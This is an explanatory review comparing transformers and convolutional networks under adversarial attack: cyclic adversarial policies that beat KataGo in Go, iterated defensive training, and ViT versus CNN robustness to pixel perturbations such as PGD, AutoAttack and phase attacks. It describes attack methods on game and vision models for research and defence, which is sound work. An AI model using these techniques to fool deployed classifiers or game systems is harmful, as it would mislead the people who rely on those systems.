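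KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to the training games in February 2024. By May, the retrained cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng's team then needed only 293 more GPU-days to train another cyclic adversary, which makes larger rings. It won 75 per cent of games against the May network at 4,096 visits.

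### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the 2022 KataGo network against the original adversary, then retrained the adversary against the improved network, and repeated the cycle until they had nine successive defenders. In each defence stage, 18 per cent of the games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play, which kept up KataGo's general strength.

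The nine defence stages took only 282 GPU-days in total, compared with 5,114 for the attack stages. Each defender soon won over 95 per cent of its games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against, and it also beat all the earlier adversaries. The final defender was still far above human level, though 107 Elo points weaker than the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

But the ninth adversary, trained against the final defender, won 42 per cent of games even when the defender used 65,536 visits. Two new adversaries from outside the arms race also beat the final defender when it used little search. One passes several times at the start of the game, and the other leaves many of its own stones open to immediate capture. *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo ignores these stones and connects parts of its ring, which uses up its own liberties, and the adversary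 captures the whole ring on the next move.

The table shows how often the new adversaries beat each program, where Tseng and colleagues report it.

| Program under attack | Adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger rings | – | 75% | 56% |
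| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary (cyclic) | – | 59% | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh, leaves stones open to capture (cyclic) | 81% | 4% | – |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Fresh, passes at the start (cyclic) | 91% | 5% | – |
| ViT | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% |

The table doesn't show that transformers are easier to exploit, even though the ViT has the highest figure in the last column. The ViT is a much weaker player than the others at 65,536 visits, and it is the only program in the table that wasn't trained against rings. The original KataGo wasn't either, so it is a fairer comparison in that respect, and it lost 72 per cent of its games with ten million visits.

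Both defences did make attacks harder. Against the December 2023 network, the retrained adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, which suggests that fewer variants still worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to make that attack work by hand at 512 visits. The attack with larger rings was easier to copy, and it beat the same network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt.

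### Too few rings to learn from

The ViT and KataGo share their input features, output layers, search and self-play training. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play makes them vulnerable, because a program that only plays opponents with its own habits has little reason to explore.

Wu's comments suggest why self-play would go wrong on rings in particular. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, and Wu adds in a forum thread, *Ars Technica article about go*, that miscounting a ring's liberties often does no harm, for example because the ring has enough liberties anyway. Training would therefore penalise the mistake even less often than rings appear.

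In the discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu compares the faulty count to an easy programming mistake. Code that explores a graph is usually shorter and uses less memory if it doesn't record where it has already been, but it fails when the graph contains a loop. Wu suspects that KataGo's network learned a similar shortcut.

Wu offered this as a hypothesis about CNNs, without direct evidence. But the saving in memory doesn't depend on convolution, so a transformer trained on the same kind of games could also learn the method that uses less memory. On this account, the shortage of rings in those games matters more than the architecture, and the ViT's failure is unsurprising.

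The first months of KataGo's new training fit this account. About two months after the developers began adding ring positions, Wu reported that the network's evaluations of many of them had shifted dramatically and were improving further with each new version. Including ring positions in a few tenths of a per cent of games had been enough to start this improvement, and Wu inferred that rings must have been much rarer than that before. A CNN can evidently learn to evaluate at least some rings correctly when its training contains them.

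Rarity alone can't fully explain the vulnerability, though. In the nine-round defence, nearly a fifth of the games were against an adversary specialising in rings, and the final defender still lost to new ones. Tseng and colleagues point out that a person who can stop one cyclic attack can almost certainly stop them all, whereas KataGo's networks learned the variants more or less one at a time.

Wu argues that the examples lacked variety. Ring fights differ in the size of the ring, whether it has a large eye, a small one or none, whether the group inside is alive or dead, how many liberties each group has, and much else. Six such features with three possibilities each would give 3⁶, or 729, kinds of fight. Self-play covers the equivalent variety in ordinary fights reasonably well, but little of that knowledge seems to carry over to rings. Each adversary exploits one or two of the resulting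 gaps, and after training closes them, the next adversary finds others.

One participant in the same discussion had predicted that a CNN that couldn't perceive rings in general might learn to avoid them in one corner, then forget this while learning to avoid them in another, so that the attacker could cycle through the four corners indefinitely. This didn't happen in the nine rounds. The later defenders failed to generalise to new rings, but they still beat every earlier adversary, possibly because their training data still included all the earlier games.

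The shortage of varied examples and the poor generalisation could affect any neural network, so Tseng and colleagues name deep learning in general, along with self-play, as a possible cause. They suggest training a program against a population of different strategies, which might produce rings without anyone supplying them. They didn't test this approach or try their ring-based defences on the ViT. If a ViT and a CNN of equal strength were trained on the same varied set of rings, and the ViT then coped better with rings it had never seen, that would be evidence that attention helps.

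## Mixed networks in Go and KataGo's change to transformers

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a like-for-like test of whether attention helps a Go program judge rings. It compares a CNN with a hybrid network, ResTNet, trained on the same games. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the adversary that had beaten KataGo won 70 per cent of its games against the CNN but only 24 per cent against the hybrid. The adversary had never trained against the hybrid, so nobody knows how well the hybrid would withstand an attack made for it. KataGo changed to transformers in 2026, but no one appears to have published a test of how its new networks handle rings.

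### Mixing convolution and attention

ResTNet stacks two kinds of block. A residual block (R) has two convolutional layers and adds their result to its input. A transformer block (T) contains an attention layer with four heads. Every point on the board becomes one token, so a 19×19 board gives 361 tokens and 130,321 attention scores per head, compared with 10,000 in the ViT Tseng's team built.

Ju and colleagues first compared 11 ways of ordering six blocks on a 9×9 board, where training takes little compute. Each network trained on 1 million games against itself, then played 2,000 games against four small KataGo networks, with two seconds per move.

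| Order of blocks | Parameters (millions) | Time per position (ms) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRRRRR (all convolutional) | 7.1 | 3.1 | 54.6% |
| RRRRRT | 6.6 | 3.7 | 56.0% |
| RRRRTT | 6.0 | 4.2 | 51.8% |
| RRRTTT | 5.3 | 5.0 | 47.9% |
| RRTTTT | 4.7 | 5.9 | 37.4% |
| RTTTTT | 4.0 | 6.3 | 31.2% |
| TTTTTT (all transformer) | 3.4 | 8.1 | 39.9% |
| TRRRRT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 43.9% |
| RTRRRT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 54.4% |
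| RRTRRT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 60.8% |
| RRRTRT | 6.0 | 4.6 | 49.1% |

The all-transformer network did much worse than the all-convolutional one, but it had less than half the parameters. It also took 2.7 times as long to evaluate a position, so by these timings it could search fewer than 40 per cent as many in two seconds. It was a poor choice under a time limit, but that doesn't mean attention is worse at judging a position.

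The best network repeated the pattern RRT, two convolutional blocks followed by one transformer block. Ju and colleagues think a network should pick out local patterns before it relates distant ones, which fits the poor result for TRRRRT. That idea doesn't explain why moving one transformer block from third place to fourth lowered the result by nearly 12 points. They report a single result for each order, and their margin of about two points accounts for chance in the games but not in training, so some of the differences between orders may be due to chance.

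The RRT pattern did hold up on larger boards. For 19×19 Go, Ju and colleagues compared a CNN of ten residual blocks with a hybrid ordered RRRTRRTRRT. To save computation, they trained both to imitate 1 million games by strong human players on the online Go server Tygem. With five seconds per move, the hybrid won 60.9 per cent of its games against small KataGo networks, and the CNN won 53.6 per cent. They also trained both designs by self-play at Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The hybrid won 58.0 per cent of its games against MoHex, a former champion program, and the CNN won 50.4 per cent.

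### Judging rings

Ju and colleagues gave both 19×19 networks an extra output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from 1 for Black to −1 for White. They tested these predictions on 24 public games between the cyclic adversary and KataGo from *Adversarial policies in Go*. The mean squared error on the rings was 2.58 for the CNN and 1.07 for the hybrid.

On this scale, a confident wrong answer has an error of (1 − (−1))², or 4, and a confident right answer has an error of 0. Answering 0 for every stone, which favours neither player, would give an error of 1, so the hybrid's average was slightly worse than that. But the same average could come from a network that was confidently right about 73 per cent of the stones and confidently wrong about the other 27 per cent. For the CNN, the equivalent share of wrong answers would be about 65 per cent.

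These shares are close to the shares of games each network lost. The adversary played 720 games against each network, 30 from each of the 24 positions. It won 70.44 per cent against the CNN and 23.91 per cent against the hybrid. The hybrid probably judged most of the rings correctly and a few badly.

The study gives a margin of about three percentage points for each win rate, which treats the 720 games as independent. The thirty games from each position are likely to end similarly, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even if each position counted only once, the CNN would have lost about 17 out of 24 and the hybrid about 6, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance.

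### Reading ladders

Ju and colleagues also tested the networks on ladders. In a ladder, one player keeps reducing a group to its last liberty, and the other keeps adding a stone to gain another liberty. The group zigzags across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured, or reaches a friendly stone that lets it escape. So the outcome can depend on a single stone in the opposite corner. People learn to read ladders fairly easily.

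To test what the networks had learned about ladders, the researchers froze all their weights and trained only a small additional output to predict whether the group would escape. This output can work only if the frozen network already contains information about the ladder. On 166,500 new examples, half of them escapes, it was right 59.15 per cent of the time with the CNN and 80.01 per cent with the hybrid. Undecided answers counted as wrong, which may partly explain the CNN's low score.

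This is better evidence for attention than the ring result. The researchers collected 1,655,000 ladders from the human games, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to explain the CNN's trouble. Also, no adversary had chosen the positions to be hard for a CNN.

However, Ju's CNN was shallow. Its ten blocks contain 20 convolutional layers, barely enough to connect opposite corners of the board. KataGo's 40-block network had 80 convolutional layers, and it also had global pooling, which Ju's CNN lacked. According to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained networks, a six-block network has too few layers to cover the whole board and may be unusually weak in fights between very large groups. A ten-block network is only slightly less limited.

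Attention may therefore have made up for Ju's CNN being too shallow, a problem KataGo doesn't have. David Wu suspects that KataGo counts some of a ring's liberties more than once. Ju's CNN couldn't make that mistake on a ring of 40 stones, because a count passed from stone to stone would get only halfway round in 20 layers. It must misjudge rings of that size for some other reason, perhaps because it has too few layers to connect their far sides. Comparing the hybrid with a deeper CNN that takes equally long per position would show how much of the hybrid's advantage comes from attention itself.

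### An attack made for another network

*Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the pure transformer before retraining against it. After retraining, it won 78 per cent. Ju and colleagues tested the hybrid with an adversary trained against KataGo and did not retrain it, so their 23.91 per cent should be compared with the 2.5 per cent, not the 78. Their figure is probably higher because their games began with the ring already in place.

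Ju and colleagues did not retrain the adversary against ResTNet, and they leave other attacks to future research. The old adversary already won nearly a quarter of the games from these positions, and a retrained one could build on this by learning to steer towards the kinds of ring that ResTNet misjudges. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *ResTNet* (2024), described the network as a defence against adversarial policies. The later title drops that description and fits the evidence better.

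The fixed starting positions also limit the comparison. They came from an adversary that had learned which rings KataGo, a CNN, gets wrong. Another CNN is likely to share some of those errors, so the 24 positions may be harder for Ju's CNN than random rings would be. They also can't show whether the adversary could lead the hybrid into forming a ring.

Both of Ju's 19×19 networks learned from human games, so their results don't show how a hybrid trained by self-play would do. Ju's CNN misjudged rings without any self-play, so self-play, which Tseng's team suspects of causing the weakness, can't be the only cause. Large contested rings are presumably rare in games between strong human players too, so a network trained on those games would also see few examples.

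### KataGo's new networks

In May 2026 KataGo's developers added experimental code for training transformers, although the playing program couldn't yet run them. On 29 July they released the first version that could. On KataGo's training site, they describe the new networks as "stronger and more efficient than all the prior models". They added the first transformers to the main training run on 25 August and prepared to use them for self-play. On 15 September they reported that training was fast and healthy, but that the transformers were probably weaker than they should be because of training problems, which they were trying to fix. By mid-November a transformer was the strongest reliably rated network in the run.

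That rating alone wouldn't prove efficiency, because the site compares networks at equal visits, which favours large, slow ones. The site estimates that each doubling of speed adds roughly 150 to 250 Elo points, so a network with a 200-point lead that ran at half the speed would be about level with its rival on the same computer. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a notice from a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, gives the developers' claim some outside support. It reports significantly stronger analysis from the same number of visits at essentially the same speed, but gives no figures.

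KataGo's results supersede Ju's and Tseng's finding that transformers play worse for the same amount of computing. Ju's and Tseng's experiments used far less training. Ju's 9×9 networks each learned from 1 million games, while KataGo's main run had collected 106 million by November 2026. Dosovitskiy's team saw a similar reversal with images: a small ViT outperformed a comparable CNN only when both had more training data.

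Attention may not account for all of the improvement. The May release also introduced Muon, a method of updating a network's weights that trains much faster than KataGo's earlier methods. An outside contributor had already used a new training method for a strong CNN released in March, and another very strong CNN followed in April. These two CNNs would be fairer opponents for the transformers than KataGo's older networks.

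### What a test on rings would need

The transformers are stronger, but that doesn't show they handle rings better. KataGo was already far above human level when it lost to the cyclic adversary, and both networks in Tseng's experiment became more vulnerable as they grew stronger. AI Sensei mentions that the transformers misread complicated fights less often, but most fights don't involve a ring, and nobody was trying to exploit them.

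Running the original adversary against the new networks would provide little evidence about the effect of their architecture, because KataGo's training has included hand-made ring positions since 2022. In Go Magic's interview, Wu says that such examples have corrected the vast majority of the positions KataGo used to misjudge, though a large enough ring with an unusual combination of features can still defeat it. The added positions were enough to stop a convolutional KataGo from losing to the original adversary, so if a transformer also withstood it, the reason might be those positions rather than attention.

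KataGo's first transformers also arrived before self-play switched to transformers, so they presumably learned from games played by its CNNs. They could have picked up the CNNs' remaining mistakes about rings along with the corrections. This makes them less independent of convolution than Tseng's ViT, which learned only from games between ViTs.

Even two CNNs can differ for this reason. "Extra Networks" lists a CNN that private users fine-tuned in 2024. In normal games it was about as strong as the official networks of April 2025, or slightly stronger, but according to the page it may lack later corrections to blind spots. A network's score on known rings therefore depends partly on when its training ended.

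A new adversary trained against a KataGo transformer would be more informative, especially if it won. A win would show that attention and several years of added ring positions were still not enough to prevent exploitation. If it failed, researchers would need to compare the result with an attack that used the same amount of computing against an equally strong CNN trained on the same games. KataGo's training data is public, and the March CNN learned mostly from it, so the materials for this comparison already exist.

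## Small pixel changes against ordinarily trained classifiers

In 2021 several research groups reported that vision transformers (ViTs) resist small pixel changes better than CNNs do, but others soon disputed this. The dispute was mainly about models with ordinary training, which had seen no attacked images. A plain ViT seems to withstand somewhat larger changes than a CNN of similar size and accuracy. But its lead is greatest when changes are limited to well below one step of brightness (1/255), which is too small for an ordinary image file to store. At the standard ImageNet limit of four steps, an attacker can make either kind of network misclassify practically every picture.

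### The evidence for vision transformers

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) make the most detailed case for ViTs in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They attacked publicly available models as their designers had trained them, because using a single training recipe might favour one architecture. The table gives some of their results for 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The ℓ∞ budgets are for pixel values from 0 to 1, and PGD took 40 steps.

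| | No attack | PGD, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.001 | AutoAttack, 0.003 | AutoAttack, 0.005 | AutoAttack, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 55.4% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 48.9% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 76.7% | 63.4% | 59.8% | 26.0% | 8.4% | 0.1% |
| DeiT-S/16 (ViT) | 77.7% | 48.9% | 30.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
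| ViT-B/16 on top of a ResNet (hybrid) | 84.0% | 45.5% | 27.7% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S (transformer with local windows) | 81.8% | 40.0% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S (CNN with transformer features) | 82.7% | 42.4% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, 32x4d version (CNN) | 77.6% | 28.2% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16 (CNN) | 71.6% | 26.3% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

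Shao and colleagues contrast the best ViT's 59.8 per cent with VGG-16's 16.7 per cent. That ViT had sharpness-aware training, which is designed to find weights where the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The same architecture scored 39.8 per cent with more usual training, so a third of the 59.8 per cent may come from a method that none of the CNNs received. Mondal and Jagtap wrongly credit the 59.8 per cent to adversarial training, which this model did not have.

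DeiT-S and ResNet-50 are a fairer comparison because they are similar in size, were trained only on ImageNet, and have almost identical clean accuracy. Under AutoAttack at the smallest perturbation budget, DeiT-S had 30.2 per cent accuracy and ResNet-50 had 13.2 per cent.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) found a similar gap with a 20-step PGD attack. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 of a brightness step, the attack fooled ViT-B/16 on 63.6 per cent of images and ResNet-50 on 86.3 per cent. At one full step, the figures were 97.5 and 99.5 per cent. The ViT was trained on a larger collection of images before ImageNet, and Benz and colleagues say that with public models it is nearly impossible to rule out influences other than architecture.

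### Reading accuracy against the budget

The ViT-S/16 and ResNet-50 rows show how much the budget matters. The four budgets of 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and 0.01 are about 0.26, 0.77, 1.3 and 2.6 steps of brightness on a 0–255 scale. Under AutoAttack at 0.001, ViT-S/16 still classified 481 of the 1,000 images correctly and ResNet-50 classified 132, a lead of 349 for the ViT. At 0.003, they classified 60 and 2 correctly, so the ViT's score was thirty times as high but its lead had shrunk to 58. The ViT led by 5 images at 0.005 and had no lead at 0.01.

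These two models don't need to be tested at the standard budget of 4/255 (about 0.016). Their accuracy is already zero at a smaller budget, and a larger budget allows all the same changes.

ViT-S/16 kept 6.0 per cent accuracy at a budget of 0.003, less than ResNet-50 kept at 0.001. An attacker therefore needs less than three times the budget to reduce the ViT to the accuracy ResNet-50 had at 0.001. The ViT is less sensitive to small changes, but the standard budget is nearly sixteen times the smallest one in the table.

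The smallest budget is also hard to use in practice. Image files normally store brightness in whole steps, so rounding erases a quarter-step change when the image is saved. An attacker would usually have to feed numbers straight into the network instead of uploading a photograph.

At very small budgets, mistakes on clean images can also make a model look easier to attack than it is. With a budget of a tenth of a step, Benz and colleagues report attack success of 44.9 per cent against a ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet alone and 35.8 per cent against ResNet-50. These rates include images that the model got wrong before the attack, which made up 20.8 per cent of the total for the ViT and 7.0 per cent for ResNet-50. Of the images each model had classified correctly, the attack flipped about 30 per cent for the ViT and 31 per cent for ResNet-50.

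### False leads from weak attacks

At a perturbation budget of 0.001, Swin-S was more accurate than ResNet-50 under PGD (40.0 against 28.2 per cent) but less accurate under AutoAttack (7.9 against 13.2 per cent). Testing with PGD alone would therefore have ranked the two models incorrectly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is weaker still. It computes the gradient once and changes every pixel by the full budget in a single step. In Benz's tests with a budget of three brightness steps, FGSM reduced accuracy to 32.7 per cent for ViT-L/16 and 6.1 per cent for ResNet-50, while PGD reduced both to zero.

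FGSM can also give misleading results in the CNN's favour. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) compared ViTs and ResNets under attacks that could change each pixel by at most one brightness level. Among models pre-trained on 12.8 million images, the ResNets did better under FGSM and the ViTs did better under PGD. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suspect that the ViT's first layer is responsible. That layer processes each whole patch with one large linear operation, so the first gradient tends to give a pattern coordinated over a wide area, which helps an attack that takes only one step.

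Their own PGD attack was fairly weak. It took eight steps, each changing a pixel by one eighth of a brightness level, so a pixel could reach the one-level limit only if all eight steps went in the same direction. If the gradient's sign flipped for a single step, the pixel would finish at six eighths of a level.

Shao's group checked whether their PGD attack had stopped too early. As they added steps, the loss on ViT-S/16 levelled off well below the loss on ResNet-18, which suggests that more PGD steps wouldn't close the gap. But AutoAttack did more damage than PGD. At 0.003, it reduced ViT-S/16's accuracy to 6.0 per cent, compared with 24.6 per cent under PGD.

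Attacks that use no gradients avoid one possible source of error, but they can also be weak. Benz and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's predicted label and gradually shrinks a change that already fools the model. The changes it found had an average ℓ2 length of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 1.74 for ResNet-50, while a white-box attack that also looks for the smallest successful change needed only 0.47 and 0.37. Most of the ViT's apparent advantage under the Boundary Attack therefore arises because that attack was further from the best available attack on the ViT than on the CNN.

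A mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on the strength of an attack. Shao and colleagues obtained one by adding random noise to an image many times, removing some of the noise with a separate network, and letting the classifier vote. If the top class wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up a share p₂, no change with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result, where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.90 and 0.10, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or 0.32. In practice the shares come from a sample of votes, so the guarantee holds with high probability.

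At a radius of 0.5, the method certified 39.7 per cent of images for ViT-S/16 and 26.8 per cent for ResNet-50. But the guarantee covers the whole voting system, and the denoising network worked better with the ViT. Before any attack, accuracy on noisy images after denoising was 64.8 per cent with the ViT and 47.8 per cent with the ResNet. The certified figures are 61 and 56 per cent of these accuracies, so much of the gap comes from how well each model classifies images with leftover noise.

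### Matching the training

Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *RobustART*, removed most of the differences in training by running 49 architectures through up to 100 passes over ImageNet, with the same alterations to the training images. The ViTs still did better under attack than CNNs of comparable size, but the CNNs did better on natural corruptions such as blur.

The one remaining difference was that the CNNs used SGD, an older method of updating the weights, while the transformers used AdamW because they train badly with SGD. This probably doesn't explain the ViTs' lead, because when Tang's group trained ordinary CNNs such as ResNet with AdamW, the CNNs usually became easier to attack.

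Tang and colleagues ran nine kinds of attack and calculated a worst-case score, which counts an image only if the model withstands all nine. ViT-B/16 scored 22.3 per cent at half a brightness step, 0.06 per cent at two steps and zero at eight. WideResNet-101-2, a large CNN, scored 9.6 per cent at half a step. RepVGG-B3, a CNN with almost the same size and clean accuracy, scored 4.1 per cent, so similar CNNs can differ by more than a factor of two.

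The models were trained the same way, but this suited ViT-B/16 less well than ResNet-50. The ViT reached only 66.7 per cent on clean images, about ten points less. With a recipe designed for ViTs it reached 75.1 per cent, but its worst-case score at half a step fell from 22.3 to 18.7. Proper training therefore shrinks the ViT's lead over the CNNs but doesn't eliminate it. Tang's group also found that altering the training images more heavily usually lowers robustness to attack while improving robustness to natural corruption. DeiT is trained on heavily altered images, which may have lowered its robustness to attack in Shao's comparison.

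Studies disagree on whether more training data makes models harder to attack. Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared models first trained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, and found that more data made both architectures harder to attack. Larger models also did better, up to about 300 million parameters. But Tang and colleagues found that adding the 12.8-million-image collection lowered the worst-case score of both CNNs and ViTs. In Shao's tests, a ResNet-50 trained on 940 million extra images kept 8.1 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, less than the one trained without them. Bhojanapalli's eight-step attack is the weakest of the three tests, so some of the benefit found with it may not hold against stronger attacks.

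### Fine detail and broad patterns

The usual explanation for the ViTs' lead is that they rely less on fine detail. Any image can be written as a sum of waves of light and dark. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas, such as a bright sky over dark ground, and high-frequency waves make up fine detail, such as fur, grain and sharp edges. For example, the pixel rows 6, 6, 4, 4 and 6, 4, 6, 4 have the same average and the same size of variation, but the first changes slowly and the second changes at every pixel, which is the highest frequency possible.

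To test this explanation, Shao and colleagues split PGD's changes by frequency and added only one part to the photograph, either the lowest 32×32 of the 224×224 frequency components or a 192×192 block at the high end. With a budget of 0.01, the low-frequency part left ViT-B/16 with 55.8 per cent accuracy and ResNet-50 with 59.0 per cent. The high-frequency part left ViT-B/16 with 33.4 per cent and ResNet-50 with 3.3 per cent, so the CNN's extra weakness was to changes in fine detail.

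However, this attack was not adaptive, because the filter removed part of each change only after PGD had computed the whole change. An attacker limited to fine detail from the start could probably find a more effective change, so ViT-B/16 might keep much less than 33.4 per cent. It kept 0.9 per cent when nothing was filtered out.

A hybrid version of ViT-B/16 takes its patches from the output of a ResNet instead of the raw image. This raised clean accuracy from 75.7 to 84.0 per cent, but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.001 from 39.8 to 27.7 per cent. Under the high-frequency part of the 0.01 attack, the hybrid's accuracy fell to 7.3 per cent. Shao and colleagues conclude that convolutional layers pick up fine detail that helps on clean images but gives an attacker more to exploit. Swin's low score fits this, since its attention is local. But the best model under AutoAttack in Tang's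 study was ViTAE-S, which also combines features of both designs, so adding some locality doesn't always make a transformer easier to attack.

Benz and colleagues filtered the photographs and found that removing fine detail lowered the CNNs' accuracy sooner, while removing broad patterns hurt the ViTs most. They also suggest a second explanation, which is that a convolutional filter responds to the same pattern anywhere in the image, so an attacker may be able to add a little evidence at every position. They trained three small networks of about equal size to tell one picture with a vertical stripe from one with a horizontal stripe. The attack on the CNN drew faint stripes all over the picture, while the attack on a network without shared filters drew one in the middle. The smallest successful change was 12.6 for the CNN and 27.8 for the ViT. However, two training pictures are far too few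 to settle the matter, and Benz and colleagues call the link vague.

Róisín Luo's *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2025) uses the Shapley value to measure how much a classifier relies on each frequency band. This rule from game theory divides a joint result according to what each participant adds. Suppose a classifier is 10 per cent accurate with neither band, 60 with low frequencies alone, 20 with high frequencies alone and 80 with both. Low frequencies add 50 points if they come first and 60 if they come second, so their share is the average, 55. High frequencies add 10 or 20, so their share is 15, and the two shares add up to the full gain of 70. Luo turns the shares into a single robustness score and finds that it correlates with models' error rates under attack. This correlation supports the frequency explanation, but it can't show that making a network rely on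 broad patterns would protect it.

### Attacks on broad patterns

An attacker can change broad patterns too. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked both architectures on collections of small images, with a budget of eight brightness steps. They then removed every frequency above a cut-off from the attacked images, which blurred them, and gradually raised the cut-off. For the CNNs on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose to about 40 per cent as detail returned, then fell to zero as the higher frequencies restored the harmful part of the change. The transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones when only the lower frequencies were present.

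With all frequencies restored, the ordinarily trained models of both kinds scored zero. PGD follows the gradient, so it finds the frequencies each network is sensitive to without anyone choosing them. Relying on broad patterns changes what a successful attack looks like, but it didn't prevent attacks from succeeding at this budget.

Phase attacks seem to be worse for ViTs than for CNNs. Each wave in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. Along a row of N pixels, one wave can be written as

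A cos(2πux/N + φ)

where A is the amplitude, u the number of cycles, x the position and φ the phase. Changing φ slides the wave sideways. Edges appear where many waves line up, so changing their phases separately disturbs the structure of a picture while leaving the strength of every wave the same.

Mondal and Jagtap describe an experiment by Kim and colleagues, a different group from the one behind REFINED-BIAS. Kim's group attacked amplitude, phase and pixel values separately, and compared success rates at equal levels of visible distortion. Phase attacks greatly reduced the accuracy of ViT, DeiT and Swin even when people couldn't see the changes, while ResNets stayed relatively stable. Mondal and Jagtap attribute this to self-attention's emphasis on global structure.

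The link with frequency may be simpler. Changing a wave's phase by a small amount Δφ alters pixel values by at most about A × Δφ, where A is the wave's amplitude. If a broad wave has an amplitude of 50 brightness steps and a fine one has an amplitude of 2, a phase change of 0.02 radians alters the first by up to one step and the second by only 0.04. Broad waves in photographs are usually much stronger than fine ones, so a phase attack can easily disturb the patterns ViTs seem to depend on.

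Shifting a whole image also changes only the phases, except at the edges, and here ViTs were not clearly worse than ResNets. Bhojanapalli and colleagues tried 2,511 combinations of shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30 degrees, and counted the attack as successful if any combination fooled the model. ViTs with 16×16 patches did about as well as comparable ResNets, but ViTs with 32×32 patches did worse. The weakness to phase attacks therefore seems to involve changes in how the waves line up with one another.

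### Why the verdicts differ

Mondal and Jagtap conclude that ViTs are as vulnerable to attack as CNNs, while Tang and colleagues conclude that ViTs are more robust. The conclusions differ mostly because they apply to different sizes of pixel change. Mondal and Jagtap cite Mahmood's group, who found that strong attacks reduced both architectures' accuracy to nearly zero. They also cite *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), which found similar robustness once the CNNs adopted the transformers' training recipe. Tang's ranking depends on limiting changes to half a brightness step, because ViT-B/16 had almost no accuracy left at two steps. The order of the models can also change between those two limits. Under PGD, DeiT was more robust than the CNN ResNeXt at half a step but less robust at two.

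Some papers that seem to contradict the ViTs' advantage mainly study images that differ from the training data, rather than images chosen to defeat a particular network. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) shows that CNNs with a few design features borrowed from transformers can outperform transformers on such images, which include drawings. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto and colleagues, 2022) also focuses mainly on shifted data and on whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In Tang's study, CNNs did better on natural corruption and ViTs did better under attack, so a ranking on one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

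The most striking result against ViTs is harder to interpret. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models*, Sadik, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained three networks to recognise five skin conditions. PGD lowered the ViT's score from 94.4 per cent on clean images to 27.6 per cent, ResNet-50's from 94.2 to 70.0, and VGG-16's from 84.0 to 54.4. Sadik and colleagues blame global attention, which they think spreads the effect of small changes across the whole image.

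They don't give the perturbation budget or make clear whether they attacked the CNNs directly or showed them images designed to fool the ViT. One of their aims was to see whether attacks on the ViT would carry over to CNNs. If the CNNs saw those images, only the ViT faced an attack made for it, which would be enough to produce the gap. A score of 70 per cent would also be surprising for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 under a direct attack of normal strength. The dataset was also small, so the result is weak evidence that ViTs are easier to attack, even for skin images.

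## Classifiers trained to withstand attack

Without adversarial training, CNNs and transformers both score zero against attacks at the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255. With it, the best networks of both kinds classify well over half of the attacked images correctly. Neither architecture clearly gains more, as networks of similar size with equally careful training usually finish within a few points of each other. Better training recipes and more data have raised scores by far more than that. However, plain ViTs often have an advantage against types of attack not used in their training.

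Robust accuracy below means accuracy under AutoAttack, at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, except where PGD or another budget appears.

### A matched pair

In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a ViT of similar size. They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 passes, and accuracy on clean images was almost the same (76.9 and 76.8 per cent). After ordinary training, DeiT-S had 22.1 per cent accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.001, and ResNet-50 had 17.8. The gap was 17 points in Shao's tests of similar public models, so differences in training probably caused much of it. At a budget of 4/255, both models scored zero.

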